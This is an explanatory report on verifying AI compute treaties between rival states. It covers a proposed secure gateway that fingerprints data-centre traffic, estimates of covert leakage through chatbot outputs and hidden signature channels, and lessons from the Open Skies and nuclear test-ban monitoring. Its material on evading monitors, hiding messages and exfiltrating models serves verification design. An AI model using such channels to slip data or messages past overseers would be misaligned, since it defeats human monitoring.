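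The host state might also worry that the inspecting state could guess the packets' contents from their fingerprints. If a packet held only one word of an answer, the inspecting state could compute the fingerprint of every likely word and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by making each fingerprint cover many words, for instance by grouping 100 packets.

### A coin flip between rivals

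The warden can't set every header field to zero, because some must be random to stop attackers from predicting them and breaking into a connection. If either state supplied the random numbers alone, it could use them to send hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues therefore use a coin-flip protocol, a form of the commit-and-reveal technique described earlier for design constants.

With four-bit numbers, it works like this:

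1. The host state's device picks 1011, and the inspecting state's device picks 0110.
2. Each device adds a long random string to its number and sends the other a fingerprint of the two together.
3. After both fingerprints have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and strings and check them against the fingerprints.
4. They combine the numbers bit by bit with an exclusive-or. The result is 1101.

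Without step 2, the device that revealed its number last could control the result. If the inspecting state's device received 1011, it could make the result 0000 by answering 1011. The fingerprint commits it to 0110. The long string is necessary because a device could otherwise find the other's number by computing the fingerprints of all 16 four-bit numbers. As long as one device picks at random and keeps its number secret until step 3, all 16 results are equally likely.

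The devices generate these numbers in bulk, and the warden uses them in order. Each device monitors the warden's output through a splitter, so it can detect any number the warden skips or changes. However, both devices have the numbers before the warden uses them, so the host state must make sure its rival's device can't send them out of the building, where they would help someone attack the host's connections.

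Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the same method could produce encryption keys. It could also give a pair of duplicated chips the shared session key they need.

### What the simulation and estimates show

Nobody has demonstrated the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, where it handled about 39 megabits a second. By their most pessimistic estimate, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would send out 320 gigabits of chatbot answers a second, about 8,000 times what the simulation handled.

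They expect existing hardware to be fast enough. Other researchers have turned a network switch into a warden that handles 100 gigabits a second, although they assume that one party owns and trusts it. A reprogrammable chip that costs about $4,000 could fingerprint some 410 gigabits a second using roughly 13% of its logic. Under the same pessimistic assumptions, the host state would have to store 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

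The biggest weakness is in the chatbot's answers themselves. When the guarded facility reruns a model, tiny rounding differences can change a word, so the check has to tolerate some variation. A host state could choose among the permitted variations to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of a word. For 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

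200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, the host state could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a little over two days. This is a worst case, in which every accelerator is answering customers and the host state controls all the answers. Hiding information in fake hardware failures would be much slower, at about 1,000 bits a day.

Exact reruns would close most of this gap. In the working paper, Cankaya says they would require the host state to record details such as the model, the software and the number of requests that the accelerators processed together. A computer could then reproduce the original rounding errors, even on different hardware. So far he has only an unoptimised proof of concept for one small model.

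### What the gateway cannot see

All the estimates assume the gateway is the only way data can leave the site. A hidden cable, a radio transmitter or signals on the power lines would bypass it. Cankaya thinks keeping such channels below about 1,000 bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send out, but a short answer would take a few seconds.

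The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it doesn't prevent the work itself. A host state could train a forbidden model, keep it inside and use it to answer a few important questions. The gateway also does little to stop hidden instructions from coming in, because customers can send almost any text or image.

The gateway also can't monitor data centres that the inspecting state doesn't know about. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of Cankaya's working paper, objected that the states would still need a mutually trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that the problem was important but left it outside his proposal.

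A training cap would also be hard to verify from outgoing traffic. Runs of 10^25 and 10^27 operations could produce finished models of the same size, so their traffic might look much the same. The guarded facility would have to rerun samples of the declared training and check that this training accounted for the accelerators' time. Cankaya says that monitoring training would require either a boundary around the whole cluster or devices on the much faster links inside it. Researchers are still testing whether optical splitters would work reliably on those links.

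### The facility that reruns the work

The guarded facility has access to the host state's models and customer data in readable form, so even a leak of a few bits could matter. Cankaya proposes putting the facility inside the data centre and giving it three separate computer systems, one trusted by the host state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. As in the duplicated-chip design, all three receive the same data. No verdict leaves the facility until all three agree.

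Rerunning a large model requires powerful accelerators, which a state may not be able to make. Cankaya would let each state use an accelerator it doesn't trust, controlled by a small computer it does trust. The small computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the answer the host state claims to have produced, so a rigged accelerator can't just repeat that answer.

If the three systems disagree, the states need a way to raise an alarm without giving a compromised system a new channel for leaking secrets. Cankaya lists this as an open question. The states would also have to decide whether a disagreement meant cheating or a malfunction. He proposes testing the system to learn which false alarms are common, then agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations.

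### Compared with a shared open chip

| Arrangement | Trust it removes | Trust it still needs | What it cannot observe | Can it block forbidden work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared open chip | In a secret design | In the foundry, the key loading and the enclosure | Anything the accelerator hides from it | Yes, if all the accelerator's data passes through it |
| One chip from each state | In the rival's design and foundry | In the specification, the comparator and the enclosure | The same as a shared chip | Yes, but either state may also be able to block permitted work |
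| Secure Gateway Device | In the rival's processors | In the optical parts, the physical security of the site and the guarded facility | Work whose results stay inside or leave by another route | No, it only records evidence |

Using one chip from each state helps most against a dishonest foundry. Each state would know that a report had passed through a chip from its own factory, so it would not have to find every look-alike cell or altered transistor in the other state's chip. But the inspecting state's chip would still sit in the host state's data centre for years, and the host state could try to open it. Using two chips does not make tampering harder, so the inspecting state would depend on the enclosure as much as it would with a shared chip.

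Ilhan and colleagues find that no single technique can make chip manufacture trustworthy enough. Cankaya and colleagues cite this finding and argue that the gateway avoids the problem because it needs no jointly trusted chip. But the gateway sits outside the AI chips, and Baker and colleagues point out that such devices have to infer what the chips are doing, which leaves room for error and evasion. They see features inside the chips as the most transparent option, but also the hardest to secure.

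Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to making general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states can both trust. His advice doesn't rule out a small shared security chip, and he accepts that nuclear arms control researchers have had some success with extremely simple ones. The gateway still requires each state to have processors that it trusts, and he says securing the signal-processing chips in a network device for even one state takes years and expensive infrastructure. A country without its own chip industry would have to borrow another country's device.

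Open designs would still be useful. A state could start from OpenTitan, make the chip in its own factory and use it to protect the keys in its half of the gateway. If its rival started from the same code, the two chips would share some flaws, but each state could check the other's work against that code.

Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months using parts already on the market. This timeline is an untested requirement, but it is much shorter than the two to four years that Petrie and Aarne expect for retrofitted guarantee processors. If the gateway survived serious attempts to defeat it, states could use it to check the data leaving declared sites while they developed chips that could also count or block the computing done inside those sites.

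## How the Open Skies Treaty and the test-ban network certified shared equipment

Rival states have relied on jointly certified cameras and seismometers for decades, but nobody has yet used a jointly trusted chip or gateway under a treaty. AVNG and the UK–Norway information barrier never got beyond demonstrations and exercises. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, by contrast, the United States and Russia photographed each other's territory from aircraft between 2002 and 2020. Stations in China, Russia and the United States still send Vienna signed measurements that would help reveal a nuclear test.

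### Cameras with an agreed limit

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory and take pictures. Governments signed it in 1992, it took effect in 2002, and it eventually had 34 members, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of NATO. The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice. The observed state can propose changes to the route for safety reasons, but it cannot put any area off limits, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016).

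The two sides had fears much like those of a host state and an inspecting state. The observed state worried that the aircraft might carry better sensors than the other side admitted. The observing state worried about getting poor or altered pictures, especially from an aircraft that the observed state supplied. The treaty therefore sets public limits on what the sensors can show. The official text, in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), allows four types:

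| Sensor | Sharpest ground resolution allowed |
|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm |
| Video cameras | 30 cm |
| Infrared scanners | 50 cm |
| Imaging radar | 3 m |

Ground resolution is the smallest distance between two objects on the ground at which they still appear separate. At 30 cm, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members, and each state tells the others the model, focal length, exposure times and other details of its cameras.

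The observed state may insist on supplying the aircraft, but it must then normally provide every type of sensor at close to the permitted limit. Otherwise, the observing state brings its own aircraft or borrows one from another member.

### From the hangar to the photographs

Before a new type of aircraft can be used, other members have the right to examine it. The treaty's annexes, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* reproduces, lay down the procedure:

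1. The owner announces a seven-day certification period at least 60 days ahead. Up to 40 foreign experts may attend, with no more than four from any one country.
2. At least 14 days ahead, the owner sends the participants photographs of each sensor and instructions for operating it.
3. The experts examine the aircraft on the ground for up to three eight-hour periods. The owner has to give them access to the whole aircraft and open panels where necessary. They can take measurements and keep their notes, but they may not alter the equipment.
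4. The aircraft flies over calibration targets on the ground, with foreign experts on board.
5. Everyone analyses the results together and writes a report. If they cannot agree on its contents, the aircraft may not make observation flights.

The target for a still camera is a series of black and white bars of different widths. The resolution is the width of the narrowest bar an analyst can make out on the original negative. Suppose a camera can just resolve 20 cm bars from 1,000 metres. If the resolution changes in proportion to height, the camera reaches the 30 cm limit at 1,500 metres, and the certificate forbids using it any lower. A sharper camera is therefore acceptable as long as it flies higher. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) gives heights of 1,130 metres for a Russian camera configuration and 2,150 metres for an American one.

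This test measures what the camera can do, so the experts don't need to understand every part inside it. However, only one aircraft of each type has to pass. Further checks before each flight make it harder to substitute a different camera later:

- The side that did not supply the aircraft can inspect it, or at least its sensors, until four hours before the flight.
- Both sides check the covers over the sensors when the aircraft arrives and before it leaves. Nobody can remove these covers from inside the aircraft.
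- Either side can ask for a pass over a calibration target.
- The observed state can put its own monitors on board, normally including one at each sensor control station.

According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty*, the states also check the tools that inspectors bring and can seal any unauthorised item in a container until the inspectors leave.

The crew may not transmit any images during the flight. Afterwards, both sides watch the film being sealed in a container, and officials from one side can watch the other develop it. If the cameras produce two original negatives, the side that did not supply the aircraft chooses which one to keep. This works like the cut-and-choose method for sampling chips, because a state that wanted to doctor one negative could not know which one the other side would take. If there is only one original, the observing state keeps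 it and the observed state gets a copy made directly from it. Any other member can also request a copy.

The states practised these procedures for years before the treaty took effect. Spitzer counts more than 400 trial flights in the preceding ten years, and Germany hosted two trial certifications of five foreign aircraft each in 2000 and 2001. Ten countries later got their own aircraft certified, and ten others shared one sensor pod, a container of cameras that fits on a C-130 transport plane. The pod is the closest Open Skies came to a shared module, but its owners were all NATO allies.

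### Digital cameras and the Tu-214ON

The treaty specified black-and-white film for still cameras, but members could approve other recording media by consensus in the Open Skies Consultative Commission. Film became harder to buy and process as digital photography replaced it, but digital cameras were harder to certify. Experts can photograph a lens and measure its focal length, but opening a camera doesn't show them what its software does.

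In 2016 Russia asked to put digital cameras on its Tu-154 observation aircraft. Some critics said the cameras would let Russia gather more precise intelligence than other members could, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The members still approved the camera for two Russian aircraft that year.

Russia then wanted to use its newer Tu-214ON aircraft. Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018) reports that the first stage, in May 2018, included four demonstration flights with inspectors on board and an examination of the ground equipment that processes the images. In September, 72 experts from 23 countries spent ten days at the Kubinka airfield near Moscow, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. On 11 September, the American delegation refused to sign the final document. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies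 Treaty* says the United States was the only one of the 23 to dissent and gave no explanation. A Russian official said the head of the American delegation had cited direct instructions from Washington.

The refusal lasted 13 days, until the United States signed on 24 September, as Russian Aviation's *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights* (2018) reports. SOFREP's *Russian surveillance aircraft gets certified for Open Skies flights over US soil* quotes a State Department statement that US and allied experts had verified that the aircraft and its sensor met all the treaty's requirements.

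The delay has no obvious technical reason. According to The War Zone's *Russia’s New Surveillance Jet To Make First U.S. Visit*, the Tu-214ON carried exactly the same digital camera package as an older aircraft that the United States had already certified. Congress had restricted spending on the certification, but only for a budget year that began on 1 October, after the refusal. The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* reports that American officials had also complained about Russian limits on their flights and about Russia's new sensors. Political pressure therefore seems the likelier explanation, although the United States may have had concerns it did not publish.

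Technical arguments have served political purposes before. Between 1982 and 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated the verification rules of two nuclear testing treaties. In their study of these talks, van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented ordinary uncertainty in American seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw in the method.

The Open Skies rules make it easy to obstruct certification. A state that withholds its agreement to a certification report does not have to explain why, and the rules set no deadline for resolving the dispute. By contrast, a state that prohibits a flight must send all members a written explanation within seven days.

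Requiring unanimity also becomes riskier as more states take part. If each of 23 states had a 2% chance of refusing for political reasons, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.98^23, or about 37%, compared with about 4% for two states. If two rivals invited other countries to review a treaty module, they would do better to give those countries a right to comment than a veto.

### Good cameras and a failed relationship

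The treaty's more serious disputes were mostly about who could fly where, rather than about cameras. Georgia had refused since 2012 to accept flights with Russians on board, because Russia had rejected flights close to Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. In 2018 this dispute prevented agreement on the annual quotas and stopped regular flights for every member, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* explains. Russia also limited flights over its Kaliningrad region to 500 km, and the United States responded in 2017 by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii.

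The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020 and Russia left on 18 December 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*. The United States blamed Russian limits on flights and accused Russia of using the images to help plan attacks on infrastructure. Russia said it could not get assurances that the remaining members would not pass their images to the United States. In their complaints about the images, both countries assumed that the images were accurate. Spitzer likewise thinks few people disputed the images' authenticity.

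Rival states therefore trusted each other's certified equipment for longer than they trusted each other to respect the treaty. This is somewhat encouraging for a shared module. However, both countries had satellites that could photograph many of the same places, so a rigged camera would have gained them little. A rigged module could conceal a huge AI project or leak a valuable model, so a state would have reason to try much harder to defeat the certification.

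### How a test-ban station enters service

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is still not in force, because all 44 countries listed in the treaty must ratify it first. In November 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, it had 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. The missing countries include the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

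A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually known as the CTBTO, nevertheless runs the treaty's International Monitoring System. Seismic stations detect vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the ocean, infrasound stations detect very low sounds in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025:

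| Type of station | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Total | 321 | 293 |

Work had not started on 13 of the missing stations. CTBTO (2025) attributes recent progress in some difficult countries to political agreements and outreach, which suggests the remaining obstacles are partly diplomatic.

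The test-ban treaty lists the stations, and the states agree on technical requirements for each type. A contractor, usually chosen through an international tender, designs and builds the station under CTBTO guidance. CTBTO staff review the work and certify the station only if its equipment and settings meet the requirements and its data reach Vienna on time. Local institutions then operate it, as CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* explains. The host state therefore has its own people at the station every day, as it would with a security module in one of its data centres.

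If a renovation or new equipment significantly affects a certified station's measurements, the CTBTO has to review the station's status again, which it calls revalidation. In 2025 it revalidated ten stations and one noble-gas system, and certified one new station, an infrasound station in China. It was also working on or had completed 62 larger replacement projects at certified sites. New versions of the standard station software are tested and then put only on newly installed computers, so different stations run different versions.

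### Signed at the station, readable by everyone

At a seismic station, a sensor turns movement into an electrical signal and a digitiser turns the signal into numbers. A signing device, usually in or near the digitiser, adds a digital signature. The station sends the data to the CTBTO in Vienna, which makes them available to all signatories.

The device at each station signs its data with a private key that stays in the device, and the CTBTO certifies the matching public key so that others can check the signatures. The staff in Vienna therefore can't forge measurements to frame the host, and the local operators can't alter the data afterwards without invalidating the signature. The signature doesn't prove which software the station is running, as a treaty module's attestation would. The data aren't encrypted, so the host can read everything that leaves its territory.

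Tamper detectors on the enclosures report when someone opens them. The data format includes warnings for an open vault door or equipment housing, so an analyst in Vienna can see when one was opened. Maintenance sets off the same warnings, so the CTBTO has to compare them with the operators' records.

The signature protects data only after it reaches the signing device. A host could tamper with the cable between the sensor and the digitiser, or run heavy machinery nearby to drown out a small explosion. But waves from a large earthquake reach stations all over the world at predictable times, so a seismometer that missed them or recorded them wrongly would stand out. Engineers can also calibrate a station against a reference instrument.

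Stations also stop reporting for innocent reasons. The communications links were available 96.6% of the time in 2025, which means each was offline for about 12 days on average, mostly because of long power cuts and maintenance at some sites. The test-ban network can tolerate these gaps partly because other stations keep monitoring. An AI treaty that treated every missing report as cheating would soon produce false accusations.

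Certification of the network continued even after Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty. The last of Russia's 32 stations was certified a month later, in December 2023, according to TASS's *Russia completes its segment of global system to detect nuclear tests*. But until the treaty takes effect, no state can use it to demand an inspection of a suspicious site. The Executive Council that would decide on such requests does not exist yet. It would have 51 members from different regions, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026).

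### Simmons and the message inside the signature

The idea of signing data without hiding them from the host dates from the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed putting seismic stations on each other's territory. The monitoring state needed to know that the data came unaltered from its own instruments, while the host needed to know that the station was not sending anything else. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, worked on the problem.

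Encrypting the data would have satisfied the monitoring state, but the host could not have read the messages. Simmons solved this by sending the measurements unencrypted with a short code, called an authenticator, that only the station could compute. At first the authenticator relied on a secret key, so the host could not check it until the monitoring state disclosed the key. Public-key signatures later let the host check messages immediately without being able to forge them.

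Engineers also had to protect the signing key, so they planned to seal the seismometers and the signing device together in a package deep in a borehole. If anyone tried to dig it up, the seismometers would record the vibrations. A module in a data centre lacks this protection, because technicians walk past it every day.

Simmons then found that the authenticator itself could carry a secret message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this discovery to a plan that the United States considered in 1978. The plan would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would accept the answers only if they carried signatures that it could verify and the United States could not forge.

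If the Soviet Union had designed the signing equipment, however, it could have made the signatures reveal a missile's location. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, because they have 1,024 possible values. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) explains that such a leak would have defeated the purpose of moving missiles between silos to hide them.

Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Like the dishonest chip in the earlier two-chip design, the signing device chooses among several valid signatures for the same message, and a partner who knows the code can read meaning into the choice. Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes the cost for one kind of authenticator:

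authentication bits left = r − l

Here r is the number of bits that protect the message against forgery and l is the number used for the hidden message. With 30 bits of protection, a forger has about a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a valid authenticator. If a device uses ten of those bits to send a silo's number, 20 are left and the chance rises to about one in a million. The host would be unlikely to notice, and Simmons showed that under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel could be about as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

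According to ScienceBlogs, the NSA accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. That account relies on Simmons's own history, so it may not fully represent the NSA's reasoning. Cryptographers later designed authentication systems that provably cannot carry hidden messages, partly for use in treaty verification. If a signature method would let the device select its own random numbers, the two states can generate them together instead, as in the gateway's coin-flip protocol, and check that the device used them.

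Hidden channels in signatures matter more for an AI module than for a seismometer because more valuable secrets are nearby. A module that hid ten bits in each daily signature could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 days, far faster than through the deliberate mismatches described earlier, and without causing visible faults. A review of the module's signature method should therefore look for hidden channels as well as ways to forge a signature.

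### Comparison with a security module

| Feature | Open Skies aircraft | Test-ban station | AI security module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public performance limits | Maximum sharpness for each sensor | Minimum requirements for each type of station | Could cover reports and counting accuracy, but not every hidden function |
| Physical access | Foreign experts open panels and fly on board | Local staff every day; CTBTO visits | Sealed in use; laboratories destroy samples |
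| Known outputs for comparison | Bars of known width | Earthquakes that other stations record | Test jobs of known size |
| Number of devices | At most a few dozen aircraft | 321 stations | About 278,000 with one per rack in the earlier example |
| Speed of change | Decades from film to digital | Gradual replacement | The module can stay the same, but accelerators change every year or two |
| Secrets inside | Few; both sides get the images | The signing key | Signing keys, and possibly access to the host's models |

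An AI treaty could easily copy the use of public performance limits. The two states could run training jobs of known size and check that the modules count the operations correctly, within an agreed margin of error. But this would mainly catch unintentional errors, because a chip could count correctly until it received a secret command. A film camera can hardly detect a calibration target and lower its resolution in response. A digital camera might, and the dispute over the Tu-214ON never produced a public method for ruling out such hidden behaviour.

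Certifying one example of each type would also be much less useful for chips. An expert can compare two lenses before a flight, but nobody can confirm by eye that two chips contain the same transistors. The states could not put every module through an Open Skies-style certification either, because 278,000 certifications at one a week would take more than 5,300 years. Instead, they would have to certify the design and the production process, then examine samples in a laboratory.

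AI treaty verification could adopt, almost unchanged, the practice of signing data as close as possible to their source while leaving them readable to the host. A host state could read each compute report before it left the building, and the same signed message could carry warnings about opened enclosures. Every party could receive a copy of these short reports, but not of the data behind them. Open Skies members could share photographs because their rivals were allowed to see them, whereas a host state would never agree to share its model.

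Independent cross-checks carry over only partly to data centres, because no natural event affects all data centres at once the way an earthquake affects seismic stations. The nearest substitute is a data centre's power use, which is a much rougher check.

The rules for changes and refusals need the least adaptation. A new firmware version or replacement module should have to pass a review like the CTBTO's revalidation before its reports count. If a state refused to certify one, the treaty could require that state to give a technical reason within a fixed time. The treaty could also let both sides keep using the last approved version in the meantime, unless that version had a serious flaw.

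The United States and China could also start before they had a treaty. Open Skies members spent ten years on trial flights and practice certifications while they waited for Russia and others to ratify. The two states could test modules on a few racks of commercial accelerators that held no valuable models. They would learn how often enclosures gave false alarms, and how long their experts took to agree on a report, before either state had much to lose from a mistake.
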